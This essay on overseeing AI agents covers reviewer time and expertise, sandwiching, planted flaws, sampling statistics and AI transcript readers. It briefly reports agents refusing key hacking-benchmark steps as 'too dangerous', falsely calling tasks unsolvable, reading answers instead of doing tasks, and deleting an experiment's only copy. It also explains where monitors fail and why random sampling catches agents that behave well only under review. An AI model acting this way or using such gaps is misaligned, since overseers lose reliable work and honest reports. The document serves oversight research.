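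Older research on code review suggests that competence matters more than time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes experiments from the late 1990s in which a more formal review process took longer without finding more defects, while the reviewers' expertise mattered most. This is weak evidence that time didn't matter, because a longer process doesn't necessarily give anyone more time to read the code.

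In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make review easier without changing the reviewers. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, on an agent that browses the web to answer questions. The studies used errors the agent had actually made.

In the first study, participants asked an agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Six times the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one, and only three participants noticed. In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable.

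For the third study, the team built an interface that listed each question's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the old one, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

When participants correctly rejected a wrong answer, they averaged 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two judgements out of 48. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

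If time had been the main constraint, an easier review should have raised accuracy. It barely did, and participants took under four minutes on average although they had five. This suggests that something other than the time limit was limiting their accuracy. But with only 12 participants, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. Participants could also use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces.

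### Sandwiching

Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, tests an oversight method on a task where a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the method to try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then check the results. Everyone would be in the participants' position with a model more capable than any expert, except that in the experiment experts can tell whether the participants succeeded.

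Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which participants could chat with an unreliable language model while answering multiple-choice questions. An answer key replaced the experts. The questions came from two existing collections, each of which simulates a different limit.

MMLU is a set of exam questions up to professional level, many of which need specialist knowledge. Participants had no time limit but couldn't look anything up, so they were limited by what they already knew. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, which was too little time to read a story properly.

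The results on both tasks match what the unlimited-time test would predict. Unaided participants scored 57% on MMLU even without a time limit. On QuALITY, they scored 49% in five minutes, while a team of readers in earlier research scored about 94% without a time limit.

The exclusions fit the same pattern. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for each task and excluded one from each group who did far better alone than the other four. The one in the MMLU group scored 84% and seemed unusually good at trivia, so they apparently already had the knowledge the task was meant to withhold. The one in the QuALITY group scored 89% and seemed to be a speed-reader, so the time limit apparently didn't keep them from reading the text.

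| | MMLU | QuALITY in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Four people alone, votes combined | 66% | 50% |
| Four people with the model, votes combined | 78% | 86% |
| Estimate for experts or untimed readers | 90% | 94% |

The model looks about equally useful on both tasks when judged by individual scores. With votes combined, however, it closed 83% of the gap between unaided participants and untimed readers on QuALITY, but only half the gap to the experts on MMLU. The MMLU comparison is rough because the 90% is a guess at what a committee of experts would score.

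Much of the difference is probably due to what participants could check. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story. On MMLU, they could test the model's claims for consistency, but because they didn't know the subject, they sometimes accepted confident false statements. Help from the model also brought individuals' confidence closer to their accuracy on QuALITY but widened the gap on MMLU.

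Success on QuALITY is therefore good evidence that a method can save time for an overseer who can verify what it points her to, but much weaker evidence that the method can make up for missing knowledge. Recchia and colleagues note that the main experiments on debate have relied mostly on QuALITY, and they warn that success under artificial limits on information may not carry over to harder problems.

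Success on MMLU doesn't reliably predict success on QuALITY either, because a model can remember facts well and still be poor at finding the right passage in a long document. Bowman and colleagues tested one simple method with four people per task, so their results can't show whether methods that do well on one task also do well on the other. A study that ranked several methods on both tasks could show this.

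### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

One objection to the diagnostic experiment is that planted flaws may be easier to find than the ones agents produce themselves. If they are, the company will overestimate how much its reviewers catch. It may also misjudge which limit applies, because if it plants simple slips that any careful reader can find, it will conclude that reviewers need only more time.

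*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) shows how much the choice of planted bugs affects detection, though it tested AI reviewers on only five short functions per experiment. When the bugs were textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, the AI reviewer caught every one in every run. When they broke rules specific to a field, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. For one function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, the reviewer raised an unrelated concern about sorting and declared the function correct in all five runs.

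Planted flaws aren't always easy for people to detect either. Detection rates for the silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and the pilot tests had not revealed this spread. A company should therefore plant many kinds of flaw and report the detection rate for each kind.

Planting flaws can also leave clues. Xu first wrote the leaked values by hand, and two AI judges approved all 40 examples. But a simple statistical test showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. The company can look for such clues by checking whether a crude rule, such as "reject the longer file", picks out the flawed transcripts.

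Reviewers also look harder when they expect flaws. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the effect is uncertain. In *FindTheFlaws*, one clinician's agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58% after a warning that the model did badly on these questions, while the other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. Mixing a few planted flaws into ordinary work would give a more realistic detection rate than a special test session, but someone would have to remove them before the code goes into use.

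Natural flaws may also be in places where reviewers never look. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had found problems in the papers' code. One said they didn't regularly inspect code because it would take a lot of time. An experiment that gives reviewers the flawed file directly wouldn't detect this kind of failure, so reviewers should get a complete transcript with the flaw somewhere in it.

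*FindTheFlaws* offers material for comparing the two kinds. In three of its datasets, which cover theorems, science and programming, a GPT-4 model put errors into correct solutions. Experts revised most of the flawed science solutions so that they might fool a non-expert who had time to search the web, which makes those flaws suitable for testing competence. Another dataset contains model-written arguments about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Nobody inserted individual errors into these arguments, but in half of them the model had to defend the wrong answer.

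With natural errors, the company again lacks a reliable answer key. In the surgical arguments, 1,077 sentences drew an objection from at least one of the two medical reviewers, but only 598 drew objections from both. With a planted flaw, the company knows what it changed. It could run the diagnostic on both kinds, using only natural flaws that independent experts agree on, and see whether extra time and extra expertise each help about as much with natural flaws as with planted ones. This would leave out the subtlest natural flaws, which experts are most likely to disagree about or miss.

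## How should scarce expert time be spent?

A company whose reviewers lack time rather than skill must still choose which transcripts they read. The security engineer can read 40 of the 1,000 transcripts her company's agents produce each week. Suppose no AI reader has sorted them for her. Assume also, for now, that she finds every flaw in the transcripts she reads.

### What a random sample can show

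The simplest rule is to draw the 40 transcripts at random. If a share f of all transcripts is flawed, the chance that n random ones include at least one flaw is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a flaw rate of 1% and 40 transcripts, the chance is about 33%.

By the same formula, if 7.2% of transcripts were flawed, she would still draw 40 clean ones 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, 40 clean transcripts therefore rule out only flaw rates above about 7%, so the week's output could contain anywhere from zero to about 70 flawed transcripts. After n clean transcripts, the upper bound on the flaw rate at that confidence is roughly 3/n.

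To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, she needs about 3,000 clean transcripts, which would take her 75 weeks. If she finds one flaw, she needs about 4,750 transcripts in total for the same bound. The company will probably have replaced its agents by then, so her sample would mix transcripts from old and new agents.

Reviewers also miss some flaws. If a reviewer catches a share d of the flaws in the transcripts she reads, her chance of finding none in n transcripts becomes (1 − fd)ⁿ, where f is the share of transcripts with a flaw. She then needs to read about 1/d times as many transcripts to have the same chance of finding one.

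| Flaw rate to rule out | Clean transcripts needed if she catches every flaw | If she catches 80% | Time needed at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 375 | 9 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,750 | 94 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 37,500 | 18 years |

A reviewer who catches only 20% of flaws would need 15,000 clean transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000. For the signing routine, the catch rate is zero, so no number of clean transcripts is enough.

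Even a tight bound doesn't show that a rare, severe event hasn't happened. The agents produce 52,000 transcripts a year, so a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 still means 52 flawed transcripts, any of which could be one where an agent leaks the customer database. If one of this week's 1,000 transcripts contains such a leak, reading 40 at random gives the engineer a 4% chance of opening it. She would have to read 950 to have a 95% chance. If she catches only 80% of the flaws she reads, even reading all 1,000 would give her only an 80% chance of finding the leak. Random sampling is good for measuring common flaws, but a company worried about a single catastrophic action has to prevent it or search for it specifically.

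### Choosing which transcripts to read

The engineer can do better than picking transcripts at random if she knows something about where flaws occur. Suppose the agent changes code that handles logins or payments in 100 of the 1,000 transcripts, and six of the week's ten flaws are in those 100.

She could stratify the sample by sorting the transcripts into groups and drawing at random from each. If she drew in proportion to the groups' sizes, she would read four login and payment transcripts and 36 others. She would find no more flaws on average than with a plain random draw, but she would be sure to read some transcripts from each group. She only needs a way to sort the transcripts without reading them, such as by which files the agent changed.

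She could instead weight the sample by risk and read more transcripts where flaws are more likely or would do more damage. This assumes her risk estimates are roughly right. The table shows how many flaws she would find in an average week if they are and if they aren't.

| How she chooses 40 transcripts | Six of ten flaws are in login and payment code | All ten flaws are elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
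| At random | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stratified in proportion to size | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 30 from login and payment code, 10 from the rest | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| 40 from login and payment code | 2.4 | 0 |

By reading only login and payment code, she finds six times as many flaws as she would in a random draw, provided her guess is right. But if the flaws are all in other transcripts, she finds none and can't tell that she guessed wrong, because she never opens those transcripts. Reading the ten transcripts from the rest is how she would eventually discover the mistake.

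They also let her estimate the total number of flaws if she weights each flaw she finds by the inverse of its chance of selection. A flaw among the 30 counts as 3.3 flaws, since she read 30 of 100. A flaw among the ten counts as 90. The estimate is right on average, but it jumps by 90 whenever she finds a flaw in ordinary code, so a very small random share makes it very unsteady.

Uncertainty-based selection sends experts the items on which a model is least confident. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses it to label data. The method accepts a model's answer where the model is confident and has an expert label the rest, while limiting the share of errors in the labelled dataset. *RLTHF* (2025) applies a similar idea to the human preference data used to train language models. A model labels most of the data, and people review only the examples it has probably mislabelled.

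Having people check the items a model is least sure about works if low confidence goes with error, but it misses confident mistakes. *ACT as Human* (2025) measured the effect of these misses. A critic model reviewed machine-made labels, and people checked the ones it doubted most. Even when people could check as many labels as there were errors, the critic overlooked some of the errors, and models trained on the resulting labels did slightly worse. Letting people check a further 10% nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

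Random spot checks are a more systematic protection. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an expert reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold, plus a random share of those above it. The company chooses what share of all errors may escape review. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error above it, because that error represents many that nobody checked, and falls slightly when an expert finds an error below it. With a 5% spot-check rate and a target of 10% of errors escaping review, the rise is 170 times the fall.

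The procedure needs no assumption about how good the confidence scores are. Bad scores make it send more work to the expert, but they don't break the guarantee. The share of errors that escape differs from the target by at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / N

where γ is the spot-check rate, η sets how far the threshold moves at each step, and N is the expected number of errors so far. Without spot checks, γ would be zero and the guarantee would disappear.

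The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With γ at 0.05 and η at 0.1, the formula gives 30/N. The engineer's agents produce ten flaws a week, so after one week the bound is 300 percentage points, which is meaningless. It would take 3,000 flaws, or nearly six years, to bring it down to one point. This is a worst case, and the method may do much better in practice. But in Gibbs and colleagues' tests on chatbot safety, 21% to 30% of the answers were unsafe, a much higher error rate than in her transcripts. They also assume that the expert is always right, so the method can only help with volume-limited oversight.

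For rare errors, they offer a looser target that caps the share of all decisions that are both wrong and unreviewed. But a company that set the cap at 2% when only 1% of its transcripts were flawed would meet it without reviewing any of them.

Labelling a random share of runs also protects against errors when the agents change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated an evaluator reusing human labels from an earlier calibration set to estimate results on new runs. With 600 old labels, the estimates were off by 0.188 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 4,800 they were still off by 0.077. Labelling a random 12% of the new runs reduced the error to 0.02 or less. The paper doesn't give the total number of new runs, so it's unclear whether the random sample required fewer labels.

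How large the random share should be depends on how much the company trusts its guesses about risk. Besides its statistical value, a random share helps prevent an agent from behaving well only in the transcripts it expects people to read, because the agent can't predict a random draw.

### Do reviewers stay accurate when flaws are rare?

The arithmetic so far uses a fixed detection rate for the reviewer. Research on visual search suggests that this rate falls when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

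The effect also appears among professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were well within their abilities.

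Prevalence was not the only difference between the two conditions, since the radiologists knew that the later session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that this would have reduced the difference they found. They could not have run a cleaner comparison, because raising the cancer rate in the clinic to 50% would have revealed the study, and a laboratory version at 1% would have required thousands of normal cases.

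The largest synthesis of these experiments, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and supports the effect. It separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change, and professionals did not differ significantly from novices.

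The true shift may be smaller than reported. Caruso and colleagues found signs of publication bias, with smaller studies reporting more extreme shifts, and they lacked the data they needed for more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they were right, and few workplaces give that kind of feedback.

A higher criterion is hard to classify as either of the two limits. The reviewer knows enough to recognise the flaw and may have enough time, but she sees something odd and decides it is probably fine. Rare targets can also make people stop searching sooner, so they miss targets as they would under a shorter time limit. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on 60 people who searched for targets present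 in 10% or 50% of trials. If it is right, making the work more engaging might help reviewers more than telling them to be suspicious.

Because of this effect, the diagnostic experiment in the previous section probably overstates what reviewers catch in ordinary work, since it put flaws in half of the transcripts. A company that measured a detection rate of 88% in that experiment would calculate that it needs about 3,400 clean transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000. If the detection rate in daily work were 70%, it would actually need about 4,300. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this drop for transcript review, which takes much longer than looking at an image.

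The evidence that reviewers get worse over a long session is weaker. The idea of a "vigilance decrement" comes from the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. Laboratory studies have often reproduced the effect, and some countries limit how long airport screeners and cervical-cancer screeners may work without a break.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) looked for the vigilance decrement in the records of 360 experts who had read mammograms from 1,069,566 women. The share of cancers they detected didn't change over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the recalls they avoided would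 have been false alarms.

Earlier studies of real work disagree. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found that readers detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases and raised 19% fewer false alarms. A study of 16 radar operators and another of baggage screeners who could work for up to an hour found no decline. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers in both countries may have required stronger evidence to flag a case as they worked, with a larger increase in missed cancers in Norway.

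The British experts chose their own pace and breaks, so a company can't assume that reviewers who have to keep up with a queue of approval requests will be as steady. But the study gives little reason to impose short sessions on people who can stop when they like.

### What planted flaws do to detection

If people miss flaws because they expect few, planting more flaws should help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and searching in pairs. Only bursts of trials with many targets and immediate feedback helped people detect more of the rare targets, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

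*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) replicated the benefit with 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Scattering the planted targets through the session worked about as well as presenting them in one burst, and this time false alarms didn't rise. In a later experiment with 32 students, planted targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%.

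The benefit was limited to the kind of target that was planted. When students looked for both Ts and Os but all the planted targets were of one letter, they got no better at detecting the other. Eye tracking suggested that this was because students looked first at shapes that resembled the planted target and inspected no more of the display than before. If a company plants only leaked passwords, its reviewers may therefore get better at spotting leaked passwords but not disabled tests.

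Planted flaws also use up reading time. In the 32-student experiment, a quarter of the trials were planted. If a quarter of the engineer's 40 transcripts were planted too, she would read only 30 real ones. At a detection rate of 75.6%, she would find as many real flaws as if she had read about 23 transcripts and missed nothing. Without planted flaws, she would read 40 real transcripts at a detection rate of 68.0%, which is equivalent to reading about 27 and missing nothing. A reviewer who is short of time would therefore find fewer real flaws with planting at that rate than without it.

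The better reason to plant a few flaws is that they measure d, which the company needs to interpret clean transcripts. Airports already do this with scanners that insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags. The scanners notify screeners as soon as they spot one and record the results. In the United States, screeners who fall below a standard have to retrain. The company should leave planted flaws out when it estimates its agents' flaw rate. It should also consider what feedback it gives, since telling reviewers after each transcript that it was clean would remind them how rare flaws are.

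### A few expensive labels or many cheap ones?

Experts also spend time labelling cases, for example as "secure" or "insecure", so that a model can learn to judge new ones. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, which likewise relies on a small number of trusted judgements. A company with a fixed budget can buy a few careful labels or many hasty ones.

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) is an early direct test of this trade-off. Mallen and Belrose set made-up prices of $1 for a correct label and $0.10 for a less reliable one from a small language model. They trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on the cheap labels and then on the correct ones, and tested it on yes-or-no questions about language and general knowledge.

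The best way to spend the money depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only cheap labels worked best, because the model barely learned the task from the few correct labels that this money could buy. Between $256 and $512, a mixture worked best. From $1,024, buying only correct labels worked best. The table gives the best results for a slightly different set of tasks, where a few cheap labels were still worth buying at about $1,000.

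| Budget | Accuracy with the best mixture | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, buying nine cheap labels for every correct one split the money about equally between the two. Cheap labels were useful partly because of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable model trained on flawed labels becomes more accurate than the labels. Once the model had enough of them to learn what the task was, adding more did not help.

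Mallen and Belrose also tried uncertainty sampling, buying correct labels for the examples where the half-trained model's prediction was closest to 50–50. With a $257 budget, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error, and it didn't rise at any other budget they report. Adding two worked examples to each prompt cost almost nothing and raised accuracy more, from 70% to 75% with a $65 budget.

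These results are only loosely relevant to reviewing agents. The tasks were binary, with known answers, and it is unclear how closely they resemble work that challenges experts. Mallen and Belrose didn't test whether the same mixtures suit a model that has to be right more than 99% of the time, which a security check might require. They also used old models. Larger models needed fewer labels, and GPT-4o mini was 92% accurate on one of the tests after training on about the smallest set that OpenAI's service accepted. With current models, correct labels may become the better purchase at a much lower budget.

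More recently, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared labels from people and from language models for training hate-speech detectors on TikTok data. Three of the four detectors did better with 25,000 machine labels than with a full set of human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. Using uncertainty rather than random selection to choose what the machine labelled again made little consistent difference. It changed the detectors' scores on the main measure of accuracy by at most 2.6 points, raising some and lowering others. Language models can already label hate speech fairly well, but cheap labels would do much less for a detector of flawed signing code if whoever supplied them couldn't see the flaw.

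*When Is Coarse Supervision Worth It?* (2026) shows mathematically that low prices don't remove this kind of limit. It compares detailed labels, such as a score on each criterion, with a cheap overall score when nobody knows how that score combines the criteria. Below a break-even price, buying some overall scores along with detailed labels works better than buying detailed labels alone, but the improvement is bounded even if the overall scores cost almost nothing. A thousand one-click approvals may therefore be less useful than one would expect from their number if nobody knows what the reviewers were approving.

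The exact division of a budget may matter less than these comparisons suggest. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied how to split a labelling budget between two stages of training. In one, a model imitates good answers, and in the other, it learns from feedback on its own answers. A wide range of splits came within 2% to 10% of the best result. This range was wider for larger models, and tests on a small model reliably predicted where it lay for a large one. A company could therefore run a trial on a small model to find a reasonable split before committing its experts' time.

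## How well can AI readers find the transcripts that need an expert?

The security engineer has time to read only 40 of the week's 1,000 transcripts. An AI reader, a language model that reads transcripts and flags some of them for a person, could go through all 1,000. How much the AI reader helps her depends on its sensitivity (the share of flawed transcripts it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of sound transcripts it flags).

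Suppose the AI reader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags nine of the ten flawed transcripts and about ten of the 990 sound ones. At an hour each, the engineer can read all 19 in less than half her week. If she recognises every flaw she reads, she finds nine, compared with an average of 0.4 from random reading. But flaws may be much rarer than one in 100, and someone has to measure the reader's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.

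### From a concern to a flag

*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build an AI reader by following one concern from start to finish. The team had run agents on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges from professional-level competitions, and wanted to know whether the agents scored unexpectedly low because they lacked the skill or because something else had gone wrong.

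They began by reading some low-scoring transcripts. In several, the agent had declined a key step as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. A keyword search for phrases such as "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. So they wrote a rubric defining no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and persistent refusal, and had a model use it to sort transcripts. They tried it on ten transcripts and then on 20. At first the model sometimes continued the hacking challenge instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its instructions.

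Next, they compared the model's labels with a researcher's on 400 samples. This exposed a kind of refusal that the rubric didn't mention, in which the agent gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable. They added it to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the reader again. Once a reader is accurate enough, a person can act on its flags, or researchers can count them to see how common a behaviour is.

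Dubois and colleagues did this with Inspect Scout, open-source software from Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The software can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel, according to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*. It has the model explain each label and cite the messages behind it, so a person can check the label without reading the whole transcript. Models sometimes report content that the transcript doesn't contain, and requiring citations makes this less common. *Transect* (2026) extends the software to turn a long transcript into an account of the agent's activities, with links to the original.

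Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, helps most with writing the rubric. A user describes a behaviour loosely, for example as "cheating", and Docent turns the description into a detailed procedure that a model can apply to each transcript. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about the tool, the speaker points out that even people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, an AI's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Experts can correct the specifics of a written procedure before the model applies it to thousands of transcripts.

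Docent had an early success on InterCode, another test of hacking skill, where Transluce reports that it found agents calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing the packages raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%. This confirms that Docent had found a real problem, but measuring how many others it missed requires comparing its flags with the right answers.

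The refusal reader did very well on such a comparison. Its F1 score, which is high only if a reader finds most refusals and raises few false alarms, was 0.998 out of 1, and it chose the right one of the four categories 99% of the time. These scores are probably about as high as one can expect, since agents usually refuse openly. The researcher who supplied the labels was also working on the reader. The paper also names GPT-5 as the model in one sentence and Sonnet 4 in the next. The revised rubric was then tested on the same validation set, so a better score there would be weak evidence of improvement on new transcripts.

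### Accuracy on harder questions

Accuracy was much lower when the question required more judgement. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026), AI readers built with Inspect Scout looked for faults in tests for agents. One test asked an agent to rerun an experiment and report the label of the orange line in the plot. The agent found the label in the plotting script and never ran the experiment, so its success didn't show that it could do the task.

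Mohl and colleagues aimed to have people check 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each set of tests. They then weighted the results to estimate the AI readers' accuracy on all the transcripts.

| Fault in the test | Model | Faulty transcripts flagged | Sound transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% |
| The agent could see the answer | Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% |
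| The answer was easy to guess | GPT-5.4 | 93% | 14% |
| The answer was easy to guess | Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 6% |
| The answer format was unclear | GPT-5.4 | 25% | 3% |
| The answer format was unclear | Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 11% |
| Tools were broken | GPT-5.4 | 74% | 11% |
| Tools were broken | Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 8% |

Many of the mistakes came from missing context. On CVE-Bench, where agents have to break into software, the readers flagged almost every transcript for access to hidden information, although finding such information is part of the task. On CORE-Bench, they flagged missing packages as broken tools, although the designers had left the packages out on purpose. These readers might improve with a better description of each task, just as Xu's monitors did much better once they knew what to compare. Mohl and colleagues didn't try to maximize performance, and both models are now several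 months behind the strongest ones.

The human grades were also an imperfect standard. The graders could see the readers' output, which may have biased their judgements towards it. Mohl and colleagues also warn that the graders may have missed faults in long transcripts or difficult code. The estimates are rough because there were few confirmed faults. GPT-5.4's true sensitivity to broken tools could be anywhere from 42% to 100%.

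Sensitivity can also mislead when it is reported without the false-alarm rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk and inserted faults into correct runs. Some faults changed the agent's actions but not its final reply to the customer. A small language model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these, depending on the type of fault. It couldn't have detected any of them, because the request and reply were identical in the correct versions, which it flagged equally often.

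Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the sound versions from the flag rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero for this reader. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these types and none of 100 sound runs, for a score of 1. When it was given every step but told to judge only the reply, it scored 0.69. By the same measure, GPT-5.4 scores 0.79 on guessable answers in Mohl and colleagues' study, while Sonnet 4.6 scores only 0.09 on broken tools.

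### What false alarms cost

Suppose an AI reader scans 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 are flawed. If it catches 90% of the flawed transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones, it flags 90 flawed transcripts and 999 sound ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. An expert who spends 15 minutes on each of the 1,089 flagged transcripts needs 272 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The reader is exactly as accurate as the one that helped the engineer, whose flags were real about half the time. The difference is that flaws are ten times rarer here. In general, the share of flags that are real is

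sf / (sf + a(1 − f))

where s is the sensitivity, a is the false-alarm rate and f is the share of transcripts that are flawed. When flaws are rare, the number of flags depends almost entirely on a, as the table shows for the same 100,000 transcripts.

| Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Flags | Share that are real | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 190 | 47% | 47 |
| 90% | 1% | 1,089 | 8% | 272 |
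| 50% | 1% | 1,049 | 5% | 262 |
| 90% | 10% | 10,080 | 0.9% | 2,520 |

Even at 8%, the AI reader saves the expert a great deal of time. She would need 25,000 hours to read all 100,000 transcripts at 15 minutes each. If she spent 272 hours on randomly chosen ones, she would expect to find about one flaw. The filter also makes flaws about 80 times more common among the transcripts she reads, which should reduce the low-prevalence effect.

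But every false-alarm rate in Mohl and colleagues' study was above 1%. An AI reader with GPT-5.4's rates on guessable answers would produce about 14,100 flags, which would take 3,520 hours to check. False alarms were common partly because the AI readers often flagged ambiguous cases that people considered too uncertain to count. A stricter rubric might remove many of these flags, but perhaps also some correct ones.

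A company could also require two readers to agree. If the second reader had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, this would cut the 1,089 flags to about 91, of which 81 would be correct. Actual readers' mistakes overlap more than that. When Mohl and colleagues combined GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 in a way that favoured agreement, the false-alarm rate for visible answers fell to 4%, from 16% for GPT-5.4 alone, but sensitivity also fell, from 70% to 39%.

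Measuring an AI reader's sensitivity takes the most work. Mohl and colleagues estimate that a useful measurement requires about 100 confirmed violations. If one transcript in 1,000 contains a violation, an expert would have to read about 100,000 transcripts to find that many naturally occurring ones, which is the work the AI reader was meant to save.

Reading a sample of the unflagged transcripts reveals little about how many flaws the AI reader missed. In the example, the reader leaves 98,911 transcripts unflagged, and ten of them are flawed. An expert who spent 75 hours reading 300 of these would have a 3% chance of opening a flawed one. If she found none, she could rule out a flaw rate above about 1% among the unflagged transcripts, but a 1% rate would still mean nearly 1,000 missed flaws. Since the reader flagged 90 flaws, she could conclude only that its sensitivity was at least 8%.

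The company can avoid this problem by planting as many flaws as it needs, though it learns only about the kinds it plants. Estimating the false-alarm rate also takes many sound transcripts. Mohammadi's reader flagged none of 100 sound transcripts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 3,600 of 99,900 sound transcripts.

### Where in the transcript is the mistake?

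An expert can check a flag in 15 minutes only if it points to the right part of the transcript. Several benchmarks test how well models locate errors in agents' work, but most are small compared with the number of transcripts a company produces each week. *CatchBench* (2026) surveys some of these benchmarks, including TRAIL, which has 148 transcripts in which people marked 841 errors, and AgentRewardBench, which has 1,302 expert-reviewed transcripts of web agents.

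*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger benchmark called Traverse, with 1,423 transcripts of agents that fixed software, operated computers or analysed biological data. People marked the first mistake in each failed run, meaning the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence the agent had and that led away from a solution. Six leading models then tried to find that step. The best accuracy was 26.8% on software and 32.3% on computer use, and accuracy fell as transcripts got longer. The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but each either flagged too many good runs or missed too many failures. A much smaller model that Rahman and colleagues trained on labels of this kind did better than all six.

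These transcripts also show why a company shouldn't use the outcome of a run to decide what to read. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Some successful runs did serious damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment, yet the benchmark scored its task as solved. A text search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so finding them required reading the full transcript.

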